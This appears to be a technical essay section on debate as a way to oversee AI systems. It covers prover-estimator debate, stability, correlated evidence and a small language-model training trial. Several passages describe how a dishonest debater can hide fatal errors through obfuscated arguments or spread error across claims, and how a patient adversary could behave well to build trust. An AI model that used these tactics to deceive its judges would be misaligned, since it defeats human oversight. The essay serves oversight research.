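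It would help to ask questions where a single flaw changes many of the answers. Suppose we pick half of the fragments at random and ask, "Do any of these contain a flaw?" The one flawed fragment would be in about half of all such selections, so the prover would have to falsify about half of the answers, and a few checks would expose a false one. But the reviewer would have to read 5,000 fragments to answer each question.

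### Debating with probabilities

With two provers, the opponent can name the flawed fragment for the reviewer to check, but only if the opponent knows where it is. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Factoring gives an example. A quick test can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number has no factors, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains none. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which.

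Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the opponent express uncertainty instead. In each round:

1. The prover breaks the current claim into smaller claims.
2. The opponent, called the estimator, gives the probability that each of them is true. These probabilities can depend on whether the earlier claims are true.
3. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims for the next round and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

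Each round also tests whether the new probabilities are consistent with the estimator's probability for the current claim. The prover gains if it correctly predicted the direction of any mismatch and loses if it predicted the wrong one. In the last round, a human judge decides the remaining claim. The rewards grow each round, so an honest prover that eventually exposes a large error in the estimator's probabilities gains more than it lost in earlier rounds.

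Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't reliably gain by picking a particular claim, because it can't predict which one is false any better than the estimator can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this on average over the questions, using not much more computation than the prover. The extra computation grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so that number has to be small.

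### When small errors must not add up

Honest provers have a harder task in this protocol because a dishonest estimator can spread a large error over many claims. To win, an honest prover needs an argument that is (ε, ρ)-stable, meaning that if every smaller claim's probability changes by less than ε, the main claim's probability changes by less than ρε. The main theorem uses ρ = 1/2, so errors at least halve at each level.

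If an argument has ten steps, all true and all necessary, and the estimator gives each a probability of 99%, the conclusion gets 0.99^10, or about 90%. The error grows from 1 percentage point to almost 10, so the argument is unstable. If a conclusion needs only two out of three pieces of evidence, and each has a 90% chance of holding up, the conclusion gets 97.2%, and the error falls from 10 points to 2.8.

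Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to the sensitivity tests in meta-analyses, where researchers leave out one study at a time to see how much the result changes. The earlier caffeine example would do badly on this test, because rejecting one of its three trials reduced the estimated benefit from 1.5 points to about 0.4.

An honest prover may fail to win with an unstable argument, which makes the protocol less useful, but a dishonest prover still can't expect to gain by lying.

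### Independent evidence

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make an argument stable by replacing each human judgement in it with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence. The idea goes back to John von Neumann, who studied how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Each piece of evidence must be likely to support the right answer whatever the other pieces support. If 101 independent pieces each support the right answer two thirds of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

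Safety then requires the pieces of evidence to be independent, because the debate is now about what most of them support. If they share an error, an honest debate can correctly establish that most of them support a false claim. For example, a comment in the code, the documentation and a colleague's report might all suggest that a function validates its input. If the documentation repeats the comment and the colleague had only read the documentation, the three count as one piece of evidence. The protocol cannot detect this, so someone has to establish independence by other means.

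*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* (2026) calculates how bad this can be. Let p be the chance that one piece of evidence is misleading. If all the pieces depend on the same fallible assumption, they are all wrong together with probability p, so the majority is also wrong with probability p, however many pieces there are. Checking individual pieces would not reveal the problem, because each one is still wrong with probability only p.

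Weak links between the pieces matter too. If any two pieces' errors have correlation c, then s pieces reduce random variation only as much as s/(1 + (s − 1)c) independent ones would. With c = 0.01, this never exceeds 100, even for a billion pieces. The analysis also gives a worst-case bound on how often the majority fails, using a standard inequality that needs only p and c. For p = 1/3, the results are:

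| Errors in the evidence | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 101 pieces, independent | 0.03% |
| Very many pieces, correlation 0.01, worst case | 7.4% |
| All pieces wrong together | 33% |
| Just over half the pieces wrong together, worst case | Nearly 67% |

The last row disproves the analysis's assumption that a fault misleading every piece at once is the worst case. A fault that misleads just over half of them can occur about twice as often without changing p. The majority can be wrong at most 2p of the time, because at least half of the pieces are wrong whenever it is, and the average share of wrong pieces is p. The supposedly tight bound is therefore too high for strong correlations. It is exact only when c is at most (1/2 − p)/(1 − p), which is 1/4 for p = 1/3.

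The limit of 2p implies that correlation matters most when an argument uses many votes or the evidence is unreliable. The theorem on majority votes assumes very reliable evidence, with p at most ε/4n for questions of length n. If ε is 0.1 and n is 1,000, p is at most one in 40,000, so a single vote is wrong at most once in 20,000 times, however the errors are correlated. An argument with 10,000 votes could still fail up to half of the time. If the evidence is right only two thirds of the time, correlation can make even a single vote unreliable.

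As a partial defence, the analysis suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates with the same prover, but a patient adversary could behave well until it had built up a good record.

### Evidence from the multilinear extension

A low-degree extension would provide plenty of independent evidence about the verdict at a point. In self-correction, each random line through the point gives another way to work out the verdict, and we can draw the lines independently.

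Irving made a similar point in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the protocol. He wrote that an honest argument must be stable and compact, and that the prover must know how to answer the claims in it. Without the last requirement, he wrote, one could do "silly things" like lifting a problem to its multilinear extension over a finite field. This would always provide a lot of independent evidence, which could be turned into stability.

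The third requirement, provability, rules this out for human judgement. In the formal version, the prover must have a strategy that gives the correct answer to every claim in the argument, for nearly all questions. After lifting, the claims would include "the extension of the reviewer's opinions equals 11 at (5,7)". A prover can't know this without a formula or nearly all of the reviewer's opinions.

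Breaking the claim down into those opinions would not help, because changing any one of them changes the value, which makes the argument extremely unstable.

### A trial with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play the prover and the estimator, with larger models as the judge. The questions were multiple-choice and covered passages that were often several thousand words long. The estimator learned from the judge's verdicts on individual claims, while the prover learned by trial and error from its rewards.

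Neither the estimator nor the prover improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%. The prover's average reward was usually negative, and it behaved much like the original model. Most reported results come from models with 1 billion parameters, but versions with 3 and 8 billion also failed to improve steadily. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

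Guan and Hou say that this does not refute the theory. They attribute the failures to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what the training method can learn, not to scale. Their evidence can't separate the two explanations, because the largest model they trained was still small and the debates were short. They also did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. The trial does show that good incentives are not enough when the prover can't break a question into relevant parts.

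### Arguments that need every step

In the same discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Beth Barnes objected that the stability condition is very strong because it requires the error in a conclusion to be smaller than the largest error in the claims that support it. She said this rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs all its steps to be correct.

This excludes cases like the program with 10,000 fragments. Suppose all the fragments are fine and an honest prover says so. A dishonest estimator can give each one a 99.99% chance of being fine, which puts the whole program's chance at 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. The prover can only object that some fragment's probability is 0.01 percentage points too low, which gains it almost nothing.

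Redundancy can sometimes help. Suppose each fragment has three independent pieces of evidence, and any two are enough. If the estimator assigns each piece a probability of 99.99%, the whole program now gets 99.97%. To bring that back down to 37%, the estimator has to assign each piece only about 99.4%. This error is nearly 60 times as large as before, so the prover has more to gain by pointing it out. With more pieces of evidence, the error would have to be even larger. A long proof can benefit in the same way if there are independent ways to check each step.

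This works only if independent evidence exists. As with votes over paraphrases, more evidence doesn't help if all of it misses the same kind of attack. And for some questions, people may have only one line of reasoning. Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments in their physics debates could also have many steps that all had to be right. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

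Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because it is short or because it remains correct unless it has many flaws. In their view, many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments. Barnes hopes for a protocol that would also accept long arguments that fail if any step is wrong, provided the debaters understand the subject well enough to find any flaw. A judge could then treat their failure to find one as evidence that the argument is sound. But the judge would first have to know that the debaters understand the subject that well, and Barnes and Christiano found no general way for an honest debater to prove it.
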